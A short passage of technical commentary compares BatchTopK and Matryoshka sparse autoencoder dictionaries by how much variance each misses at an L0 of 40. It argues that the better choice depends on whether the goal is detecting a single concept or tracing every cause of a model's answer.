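If good reconstruction is a requirement, dictionaries should have to meet some minimum, but nobody has established what it is. At an L0 of 40, the BatchTopK dictionary misses 28% of the variance and the Matryoshka dictionary misses 30%. Both miss a lot, so the requirement gives little reason to prefer BatchTopK. It would count much more strongly against a dictionary that missed 60%.

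Which dictionary is better also depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to detect one concept needs a latent that fires reliably on it, and can tolerate poor reconstruction of everything else. Missing variance is a bigger problem for someone looking for every cause of a model's answer, because an important cause could be in the part the dictionary leaves out. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that their design may be a poor choice where precise reconstruction is essential.
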